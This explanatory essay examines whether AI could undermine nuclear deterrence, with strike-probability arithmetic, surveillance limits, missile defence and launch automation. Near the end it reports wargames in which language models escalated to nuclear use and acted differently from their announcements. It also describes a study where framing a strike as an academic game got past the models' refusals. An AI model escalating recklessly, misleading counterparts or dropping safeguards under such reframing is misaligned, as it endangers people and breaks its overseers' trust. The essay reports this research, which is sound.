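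Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places and cybersecurity that a rival state can still get through, while people who prefer the race should want hardened projects and a firm threat to retaliate. He recommends verification research to both groups, as well as technical safety work, which would shorten any pause that states agreed to.

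## Could AI help a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces?

James Fearon's view that AGI would give a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival assumes that some of the rival's weapons would survive an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025, described three ways a state could prevent retaliation. It could destroy all its rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight. To destroy the weapons, it would first have to find them, and AI is good at searching through huge amounts of data.

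### The targets

Nine states had an estimated 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI. Fewer than half were on missiles or at bases with active forces.

| State | Usable warheads | Deployed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 |
| China | 620 | perhaps 34 |
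| France | 290 | 280 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 |
| India | 190 | perhaps 12 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none or very few |
| Israel | 90 | none or very few |
| North Korea | 60 | none or very few |

Most of the larger powers rely on some mix of silos, mobile launchers and submarines. A silo is a hardened underground launch tube. Rivals know where it is, so its missile survives only if the silo withstands the attack or the missile launches before the attack arrives. The United States has 400 missiles in silos. Russia and China also have mobile launchers, which are large trucks that carry missiles between hiding places. Submarines hide in the ocean, and the United States has 14 that carry nuclear missiles, with about 12 in service at any time. Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so they have to take off or scatter to other airfields before an attack arrives.

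### The arithmetic of a perfect strike

Suppose a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, five launchers survive on average, and the chance that none survives is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, the chance that none survives is about 37 per cent. To destroy all $n$ launchers with probability $P$, the attacker needs a success rate of $P^{1/n}$ against each. A 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100 therefore requires a success rate of about 99.9 per cent per launcher.

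A single discovery could make these figures badly misleading. Suppose the attacker has a new sensor with a 90 per cent chance of revealing every launcher. If it works, the attacker destroys all 100. If it doesn't, the attacker destroys only 50. The attacker still has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, and five still survive on average. But the chance of destroying them all is now 90 per cent rather than 0.6 per cent, because the outcomes for all the launchers depend on the same sensor.

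States keep several kinds of nuclear weapon partly so that they don't all share the same weakness. A sensor that detects submarines underwater won't reveal a missile truck in a tunnel. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the silos, and the same chance for the trucks and for the submarines, its chance of destroying all three forces would be about 73 per cent, provided those chances were independent. They might not be if one very capable AI had sped up research on how to attack all three.

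### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, so the difficulty is hitting them hard enough. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within distance $R$, and half of all warheads land within distance $c$ of the aim point, the chance that one warhead succeeds is roughly

$$1 - 2^{-(R/c)^2}.$$

When $R$ and $c$ are equal, the chance of destroying the target is 50 per cent. Halving the typical miss raises it to about 94 per cent. Doubling $R$ has the same effect but takes a warhead eight times as powerful, because $R$ grows with the cube root of the explosive power.

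In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that counterforce attacks, which target a rival's weapons rather than its cities, had become easier because more accurate weapons had undermined hardening and better remote sensing had undermined concealment. Both advances came from the computer revolution, well before today's AI.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that an attacker with very precise missiles could use low-yield weapons that cause little fallout. A disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make leaders less reluctant to order one.

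Even very accurate missiles would probably leave a few silos intact. If the attacker sends two warheads at each of 400 silos, and each warhead has a 94 per cent chance of success, between one and two silos survive on average, even if every attacking missile launches successfully. The owner may also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive. Intercontinental missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and an American president would have to order a launch at least nine minutes before impact to get all the silo-based missiles away, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Pimpale notes that missiles fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Against American silos, that would leave about a minute to detect the attack and decide whether to launch.

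AI would help an attacker less against silos than against hidden weapons, since silos can be found without it. The owner can also force an attacker to use more weapons by digging more silos than it has missiles, because an attacker that can't tell which silos are full has to hit all of them. Kristensen and Korda report an American assessment that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

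### Mobile launchers

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to see it, recognise it and hit it before it moves away.

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that land areas have both about 30 per cent of the time. They checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were clear enough to observe at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

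Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and they have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system of 21 radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area at a resolution of one metre only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. ICEYE, a Finnish company, now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each surveys roughly a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study, so matching that system would take about 2,100 of them and cost up to $21 billion. Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently.

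AI has its most obvious role in the next step, recognising the launchers. American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably already collect more data than human analysts can examine. A model could combine images, radar and intercepted signals, then pick out a few places worth a closer look. Winter-Levy thinks this could dramatically shrink the search area.

When launchers are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false targets than real ones. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 similar trucks. A model that correctly flags 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the trucks would produce 99 real targets and about 1,000 false ones. The launchers' owner can add to the errors by disguising them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a missile that would fit inside a vehicle outwardly identical to a common articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran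 say that an analyst could not have told the two apart even in the sharpest satellite images.

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson, whose argument War on the Rocks summarises, thought AI would struggle because so few images of launchers exist to train it on. Their argument is less convincing now because China parades its launchers through Beijing and developers can make simulated images. But an attacker would still lack data on how crews hide when they believe a war is coming, since armies have good reason never to rehearse all their hiding methods in view of a satellite.

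Hitting a mobile launcher is difficult even after a satellite has found it. Suppose the launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour, the attacker's missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. The launcher could be 30 kilometres away by then. If it has to stay on one road, ten warheads would cover the 60-kilometre stretch where it could be. If it can drive in any direction, it would take about 100 warheads to cover the possible area of about 2,800 square kilometres.

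Fetter and Sankaran's estimates are in the same range. They think an attacker would need up to a dozen warheads to destroy a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could switch roads or leave them. At three dozen each, destroying 100 launchers would take 3,600 warheads, almost the whole usable American stockpile.

AI could reduce these numbers by predicting where a launcher will go. If a model ruled out nine-tenths of the area in the example, ten warheads would be enough even for a launcher that could drive anywhere. Crews could respond by choosing their routes at random, so that a model could narrow the search only to the roads. They could also drive faster, since doubling the speed quadruples the area they could be in.

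An attacker could also send the missile new coordinates in flight. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the messages or divert the warhead. Today's ballistic missile warheads cannot steer once they separate, about ten minutes after launch, so the attacker would have to build a new kind of missile in large numbers.

Armed drones could in principle follow a launcher and strike within minutes, but only if they were already close by when the order came. In 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields, which shows that a patient attacker can get near nuclear forces. But bombers parked in the open are far easier targets than launchers that leave their bases in a crisis. To follow all the launchers, an attacker would need drones hidden across a huge country for months, with enough power to keep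 moving and a way to receive orders without being detected.

### Submarines

Seawater blocks nearly all radar and radio waves, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it and adds a lot of noise. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in February 2009.

To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every one of its rival's missile submarines. The United States, for example, deploys about 970 warheads on its submarines, or roughly 80 for each of the 12 in service.

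Pimpale thinks satellites could find submarines anyway. A moving submarine disturbs the water above it, and radar can sometimes detect the wake. Pimpale says that lasers of certain frequencies can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. A dense network of radar and laser satellites could search the oceans for them.

Fetter and Sankaran's figures are strong evidence against using satellite radar to find submarines. A shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. When the satellite scans a large area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves on the surface. AI can pick out a weak signal from noise, but a slow, deep submarine may leave almost no signal.

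Lasers have a similar problem. Suppose the water is so clear that a beam loses half its strength every 25 metres. On a round trip to a submarine 200 metres down, the beam passes through 400 metres of water and returns with about one part in 65,000 of its strength, before any other losses. If the submarine dives another 50 metres, the returning signal is 16 times weaker. A better laser or detector therefore adds only a modest amount of depth.

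An attacker might do better by combining several kinds of evidence. Winter-Levy describes a system in which AI merges sonar, satellite radar and readings from magnetic detectors, which sense how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The disturbance weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so the detectors have to be close to the submarine. Fleets of underwater drones could carry them, but if each drone could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover only about 314 square kilometres. Watching 25 million square kilometres continuously would then take around 80,000 drones. Today's drones have limited endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances.

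Waiting outside a port and following each submarine out to sea would take far fewer drones than searching the whole ocean. Chinese analysts have discussed using large groups of long-range drones to track American missile submarines through narrow passages, according to an article from West Point's Modern War Institute. If AI makes drones good enough to follow submarines for weeks, this is probably a greater danger to them than an ocean-wide search. The submarines' owner would have a good chance of noticing, since it knows where its own boats are and can search the waters around them. The owner could also release decoys, from a simple loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine to an underwater drone that imitates a submarine's movements as well as its noise.

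Russia and China have another advantage because their submarines usually stay near home, where friendly ships and sensors can protect them. American submarines can instead hide in a vast area of open ocean.

A whole class of weapons can become vulnerable for years, as happened during the Cold War. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, whom Winter-Levy cites, think the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States never became able to disarm it. Tom Stefanick, who has studied how submarine hunters and their targets might use AI, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

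### Could cheaper weapons change the answer?

Most of these limits depend partly on money. An attacker could accept short-range sensors if it could afford enough of them. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, mainly by doing the work of engineers and office staff. A state with a large lead in AI could then build satellites, drones and missiles faster than its rival could afford to respond.

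The company accounts that Pimpale uses support a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of this work for free, 31 to 51 per cent of the costs would remain, a reduction by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold reduction, AI would also have to remove two-thirds to four-fifths of the remaining costs, which include welding, launch operations and bought-in parts.

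Some of those parts could become much cheaper. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing. Its components may cost only a few thousand dollars, but it can cost more than $100,000 because its makers spread the cost of design and testing over very few sales. A tenfold saving is therefore possible, but costs would have to fall throughout the supply chain.

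Cheap hardware also takes time to build, and rivals can watch the buildup. A state could not hide thousands of new radar satellites, for example. A rival that saw them being deployed might build more launchers and decoys, or try to sabotage the leader's AI. Pimpale expects sabotage to help only if it happens before the leader has trained the AI that would do the research.

### AI can help the hider too

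Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasise that many countermeasures are crude. A state can stretch netting over roads, build dummy launchers, jam radar, send orders by landline instead of radio, or shoot down satellites once a war has begun. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. Fetter and Sankaran add that a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one, and that generative AI could make the fake messages hard to tell from real ones.

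Burdette and six RAND colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, treat hiding versus finding as one of the main contests that AI could alter. They advise the American military to explore using AI for deception, as well as for fighting with large numbers of weapons. The report is about war in general, but deception could be even more valuable for nuclear forces, because a state can deter its rival even if only a few of its weapons might escape destruction.

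Edward Geist, who co-wrote the report, has argued elsewhere that AI could improve military deception enough to offset better surveillance. The Modern War Institute article describes how AI might insert false images into a satellite feed, imitate senior officers in a nuclear chain of command, or guide drones that mimic missile submarines. An attacker would have to check whether each apparent weapon was real and whether its own sensor data was accurate.

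The hider can also exploit mistakes specific to AI. Researchers have made tiny changes to images that cause a model to misidentify them, and the same changes often fool other models too. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a state could therefore develop such tricks on its own model, without access to the attacker's. Defences exist, but researchers have broken many of them. The attacker's obvious response is to use several kinds of sensor, since paint that fools a camera may not fool radar.

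Another countermeasure is to build a larger arsenal, which is expensive, and a state might do so out of fear alone. Geist and Andrew Lohn argued in a 2018 RAND paper that AI's effect on nuclear stability could depend as much on what rivals believed it could do as on what it could actually do. A state that wrongly thinks its rival can find its submarines may build hundreds of extra missiles, and the rival may build more in response.

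### How certain would an attacker have to be?

An attacker could not properly check its odds of destroying all of a rival's nuclear forces in advance. It can test a sensor against one submarine or one missile truck in peacetime, but it cannot rehearse a strike on all of them at once, and the rival may be saving its best countermeasures for a war.

A program's estimate of its own accuracy can be badly wrong, as an American Air Force experiment showed. The Air Force trained a program to spot a missile from an oblique angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. According to a 2021 report that Fetter and Sankaran cite, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Today's models are much more capable, so the 25 per cent figure is a poor guide to their accuracy. But false confidence is still a problem for any model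 that meets something unlike its training data.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot defence system. Engineers made 11 changes to its software before it worked properly. A state that had begun a disarming strike would have no time for such repairs.

How much certainty a leader would want depends on what counts as success. Winter-Levy describes a long-running disagreement among nuclear strategists. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal is worth little, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. Others, including many in the American government, want to limit the damage if a war happens anyway, and see a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. AI could be useful to a government that thinks this way even if it did not make a perfect strike possible.

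A limited advantage could also make threats more believable, since a rival might think the attacker could survive a war. But NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes optimists about deterrence who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because it leaves some chance of retaliation. A leader would have to be desperate, or very sure of the AI, to risk losing several cities.

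### Why small arsenals are more exposed

An attacker is much more likely to destroy all of a rival's launchers if the rival has few of them. An attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying a force of 100, but a 60 per cent chance of destroying a force of ten. It also has more warheads available for each target when there are fewer launchers.

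If a strike fails, retaliation is likely to be smaller from a state with a small arsenal than from one with a large arsenal. An attacker that destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's usable warheads would leave about 440, whereas the same success rate against North Korea would leave six. Six warheads could still kill millions of people, but a government that hoped to limit the damage might see a large difference between facing six and facing 440.

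Britain's small arsenal is hard to find because at least one of its missile submarines is always at sea. If only one is on patrol, an attacker that can destroy the others in port has to track only that boat. A 90 per cent chance of destroying it is then a 90 per cent chance of destroying the whole force. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would therefore endanger Britain long before it endangered Russia, which also has silos and mobile launchers.

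China has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but Kristensen and Korda believe that it stores most of its warheads separately. Its forces are therefore more exposed to a surprise attack than the number of launchers suggests. Even AI that only detected crews preparing to load warheads or leave their bases could be dangerous, because an attacker would learn that the missiles would soon be harder to destroy. China seems to be reducing this weakness, and may now put nuclear warheads on a few missiles during exercises and on submarines at sea.

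### AI far beyond today's

Some reasons for doubting AI concern particular models and may not last. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2020 study that warned that progress in deep learning was becoming unsustainable because it needed so much computing power, but progress has continued rapidly since. Today's systems might mistake a truck for a missile launcher, but it would be unwise to rely on future systems making the same mistake.

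Other limits are physical, and greater intelligence does not change them. AI cannot make light travel farther through seawater, and if a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, a truck-mounted launcher has that long to drive away. But a superintelligence might get around a limit without breaking any physical law, perhaps by designing faster missiles or by detecting submarines through an effect nobody has thought of using. The Modern War Institute article mentions tiny changes in water temperature and swirling currents in a submarine's wake. Geist thinks some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

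The conclusion that submarines and mobile launchers will survive is therefore much firmer for the next few years than for a world with superintelligence. It also depends on the state hiding them having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares the speed at which AI produces a military advantage with the speed at which rivals adapt. If research that used to take 20 years took one, a navy might still be designing a quieter submarine when the attacker was ready. But the attacker would need time too, because its generals and officials would have to test the new system and decide whether to trust it.

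The most dangerous breakthrough might be in software. If a state has already collected years of sonar and satellite data, it could use a new model to find submarines in that data without adding sensors, and its rival would see no change. Winter-Levy thinks such a leap could open a larger window for attack than a visible building programme would. Because the rival could not count on a warning, it would need protection already in place, such as submarines that always stay deep and slow, launchers that always move at random, and decoys that look the same in peacetime as in war.

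## Could AI block retaliation or make a nuclear crisis more dangerous?

An attacker that failed to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons could try to shoot down the rest in flight, or stop the order to fire from reaching their crews. AI might help with either. Even if it doesn't, a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may handle its weapons in more dangerous ways.

### Shooting down the survivors

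A missile defence that is too weak to stop a full attack can still be very useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and its rival's interceptors have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one. If the state fires all 100, about 20 get through. But if the rival strikes first and has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each missile on the ground, only about five are left, and about one gets through.

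In general, if an attacker destroys each of $n$ missiles with probability $k$ and intercepts each survivor with probability $d$, the chance that none lands is

$$[1-(1-k)(1-d)]^n.$$

With the figures above, this comes to about 37 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent without the interceptors. The calculation assumes that the interceptors fail independently. If one decoy could fool them all, every survivor might get through.

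Decoys make missile defense harder because a missile can release light ones along with its warheads, and in space they all follow the same path. AI might learn to tell them apart, and could assign interceptors to targets within seconds.

### Golden Dome

The United States plans to greatly expand its missile defences through a programme called Golden Dome. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 asked for protection against missile attacks from every kind of adversary, including Russia and China. In September, General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, announced a more modest start, giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will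 mostly connect existing defences. The second, due by 2035, will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

The most ambitious part is a fleet of interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release their warheads. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August, and flight tests start in 2027.

The programme's budget is less certain. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still aims for a first working capability by summer 2028, using nearly $25 billion that Congress provided in 2025. The Pentagon asked for about $17.5 billion more for fiscal year 2027, almost all of it through a special budget procedure. The Senate's Republican leader has indicated that this money is unlikely to materialise. Senate appropriators have proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget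 instead.

Guetlein puts the programme's cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would roughly meet the executive order's requirements. The Pentagon had not shared its plans, so the budget office costed its own design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes a constellation of 7,800 satellites that could engage up to ten intercontinental missiles launched at nearly the same time. It needs so many because satellites in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment most are over the wrong part of the world.

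The budget office concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm even this system with a full-scale attack, but that conclusion applies to a rival whose forces are intact. If a first strike had left the rival with ten missiles, its retaliation would be small enough for the system to engage. The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* reports the office's caution that to "fully engage" an attack is not to "fully defeat" it.

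A rival could respond by building more missiles, which normally costs much less than building defences against them. If the constellation grew in proportion, each extra missile would require about 780 more satellites. At the budget office's price of $22 million each, those satellites would cost about $17 billion and last only five years. If a missile costs $200 million, stopping it would cost more than eight times as much as building it, even if AI made the satellites ten times cheaper, as Pimpale thinks possible.

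The threat of a first strike changes this comparison. If a first strike would destroy 19 out of 20 missiles on the ground, the rival has to build 20, for $4 billion, to have one more to fire. The satellites needed to stop that one missile would cost $17 billion today, but $1.7 billion if they became ten times cheaper. A state with a large lead in AI might therefore be able to afford a defence that no state can afford now.

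Golden Dome's first stage should not worry Russia or China much. A defence against decapitation might even calm a crisis, because a president who expects to survive the first few minutes has less need to fire at once. But the 2026 National Defense Strategy also promises options to defeat "large missile barrages", according to the news site SpaceWar. Chinese planners deciding how many missiles they will need in 2035 have to allow for this more ambitious defence.

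### Attacking warning and command

A state can retaliate only if it knows that an attack has happened, someone with authority gives the order, and the crews receive and believe it. An attacker could interfere with any of these steps by blinding the satellites and radars that watch for launches, jamming or hacking the links to submarines and silos, killing the leaders, or sending false messages to make crews hesitate. AI could help the attacker find software flaws quickly and produce convincing fakes.

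The usual reply is that governments built these systems with such attacks in mind. They can keep the most important computers off the internet, require codes that a faked voice message would lack, and maintain several separate ways to send an order. The United States has aircraft that can pass launch orders to submarines and silos if command centres on the ground are destroyed. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each missile submarine, who opens it only if the government seems to have been destroyed.

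Stuxnet reached Iranian machines that had no internet connection, so isolation is not complete protection. But its makers only had to break some centrifuges over many months. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to block every communication route at a chosen hour, without ever having rehearsed the whole attack. It would also have to keep them blocked, because a submarine can retaliate just as well a week later. Cutting communications would probably be more useful against missiles in silos, because the attacker would only need to delay their launch until its own warheads arrived.

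A cyberattack that only partly worked could be very dangerous, because a state that suddenly lost its warning satellites might think a nuclear strike was coming. This could happen by accident in a conventional war. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that nuclear and conventional forces may share command systems, so an attack on one can endanger the other. (Michael Horowitz is a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official.)

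*Algorithmic Stability* describes two wargames on part of this problem that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in early 2023. The 29 players, all with at least ten years' experience in national security, managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. The organisers gave one group an estimate of how capable the rival's AI was and left the other group unsure. The groups' first responses to the crisis did not differ significantly, and most players in both combined diplomacy or economic pressure with military measures. CSIS was more concerned that once fighting starts, states will want to disable their rivals' military AI, and that blinding a rival completely might set off an automated nuclear response.

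The finding that the rival's AI made no difference is weak evidence. With 29 players, only a large difference would have shown up. The organisers also gave both invented states a second-strike capability, so the games did not test how people behave when they fear that AI has taken theirs away.

### What a frightened state might do

A state that worries about losing its silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before it arrives, so that the attacker hits empty silos. This policy risks a launch in response to a false alarm. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction to his superiors.

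Petrov's choice to treat an alarm as false would be harder in a crisis. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. On an ordinary day, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in a million, an alarm has only a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that day might be one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. An officer would have good reason to believe it, but about one such alarm in 11 would be false.

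A state that fears a strike on its leaders has a reason to give officers the authority to launch nuclear weapons in advance. Killing the leaders would then not prevent retaliation. But more people could start a nuclear war, and they might have to decide while cut off from everyone else.

The Soviet Perimeter system combined delegation with automation. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, it was meant to contact the General Staff if it detected a nuclear attack. If nobody answered, it would give launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that transmitted the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Cutting the communications of a rival with such a system could help cause the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent.

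A state could go further and let a machine launch the weapons. Retaliation would then not depend on any leader surviving, and a rival could not hope that a leader would lose their nerve. But there would be nobody like Petrov to stop a mistake. The machine would also have learned to recognise a nuclear attack mainly from simulations, because there are hardly any real examples. Weapons without crews raise a similar worry. In theory, Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, could wait near an enemy's coast for years with nobody on board to question an order.

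Building more weapons protects a state's ability to retaliate without changing who decides to launch or how quickly. It adds some risk of accident, since there are more warheads to move, guard and maintain, and it could frighten the rival into adopting launch on warning. Even so, it is probably the safest of these responses, because a state that expects enough missiles to survive can wait before launching. Horowitz suggests that larger arsenals could reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. If so, a treaty that kept arsenals small might push a nervous state towards automation.

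### When AI makes these risks worse

Horowitz, who considers task-specific AI rather than AGI, thinks AI's effect on nuclear stability depends mainly on how confident states are in their second-strike capability. A state that fears losing its weapons has more reason to risk handing decisions to a machine than one that trusts its submarines and would gain little by doing so. This may explain why American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear systems, while Russia, which is weaker in conventional forces, has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan might be even more tempted.

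Horowitz thinks some of the usual fears are overstated. Generals want weapons that work and leaders don't like losing their freedom to choose, so both have reasons not to give an unreliable program control of nuclear weapons. A good program could also recognise a missile launch sooner, leaving leaders more time to think. Some analysts worry that AI will make conventional wars so fast that the losing side uses nuclear weapons in a panic, but he notes that nuclear powers already plan for sudden conventional defeat. Uncrewed submarines that stay at sea for months could make retaliation more secure for a state with few nuclear weapons.

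Other dangers depend on how much people trust automated systems. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which volunteers monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those without the aid did better. The others missed events that the aid did not report, and followed its advice even when their training and fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft after the system misidentified them.

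Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to go through three periods. At first people rely on it too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, even though it has improved, and ignore a program that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do. The most dangerous time is when officials are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Autocracies may be especially tempted, because a ruler who fears that soldiers will disobey might prefer machines.

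Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces. His argument is reassuring about the United States at present, but much less so about a state whose rival is far ahead in AI. As that state lost confidence in its ability to retaliate, it would have a strong reason to automate, but it would have to use worse AI. People also need time to learn a system's faults, and they may not get it if developers replace their models every few months.

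### Language models in simulated crises

Leaders could also come to rely on AI for advice about a rival's intentions and how to respond. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models play the leaders of invented nations and found that most of the models then available escalated conflicts, in rare cases as far as nuclear use.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent experiment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that the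 escalation was unintended.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. In 76 per cent, a model escalated to threatening an all-out strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice raised a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves.

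GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate was zero without a deadline and 75 per cent with one. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

The 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to what these models would advise in a real war. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game, so escalating often made sense. The prompts also gave one leader a high tolerance for risk and, in some scenarios, described the opportunity as possibly the last. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

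Models look far more cautious when they answer single questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons 86 per cent of the time in Payne's games.

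Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. The two players in Payne's experiment together made about 31 choices per game. If the chance of nuclear use were 2 per cent at each choice, about 47 per cent of games would include it. The scoring, and an opponent that keeps escalating, probably account for much of the rest. A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike in a single answer could therefore be a dangerous adviser over a long crisis.

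The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question about escalation five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, its answers included both a nuclear threat or strike and something milder. A leader who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be different. The models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

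Some models refuse to discuss a nuclear strike, but the refusal is easy to get around. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of the nine models tested would not answer a direct question about launching a strike. All nine took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

### The promise of human control

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted the United States and China among seven nuclear-armed states that have made this kind of commitment, along with Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea were not on their list. The 2024 agreement is a political statement, not a treaty, and it gives neither country a way to check that the other is keeping its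 word.

Horowitz sees the statement as evidence that even rivals want to avoid an accidental war. He suggests a wider commitment to human control over launches. He also suggests an agreement to share information about autonomous weapons, modelled on a Cold War agreement that made accidental clashes between American and Soviet ships less likely. But he expects the states with the least secure arsenals to be the least willing to give up automatic retaliation.

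The promise covers the decision to launch, but AI could still shape the warnings and options on which that decision depends. Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a screen showing a 90 per cent chance of an incoming attack. A human would be in control, as the statement requires, but would have little time to check whether the warning was wrong. If the country's submarines could retaliate the next day, the president would not have to decide within six minutes.

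## Could states that already have AGI deter one another?

Suppose several governments each have an AGI that obeys them. They can no longer stop rivals from building one, so each has to deter the others from using theirs. Secure nuclear forces would help. But AGI could give a state new ways to attack, and it might let one state overtake the rest without attacking them.

### Herd's argument for moving first

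In the LessWrong post *If we solve alignment do we die anyway* (2024), Seth Herd worries about the dangers of AI that obeys people. Those who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what humans intend, mostly worry about disobedience. Herd expects the first AGIs to take orders, partly because making an AI obedient is probably easier than giving it good values of its own, and partly because the people in charge like power.

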